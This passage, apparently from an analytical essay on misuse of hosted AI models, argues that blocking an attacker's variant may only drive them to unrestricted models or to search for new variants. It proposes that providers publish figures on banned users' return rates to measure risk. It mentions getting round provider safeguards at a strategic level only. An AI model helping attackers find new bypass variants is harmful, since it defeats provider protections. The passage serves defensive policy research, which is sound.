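For an attacker like this, the value of a hosted model is how much more it can do than the best unrestricted model. If that advantage is small, blocking a variant may simply move the attacker elsewhere, and the provider will record the fix as a success. A large advantage gives the attacker a reason to stay and look for another variant.

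A provider would have to track what banned users do next to know which happens more often. The most useful figures would be the share who return, how long they take, and how much of their old method still works when they do. The reports on the state-sponsored hackers and the distillers include none of these figures. Providers could publish them as totals without revealing any technique, and researchers could then replace the assumed rate r in the exposure model with a measured one.
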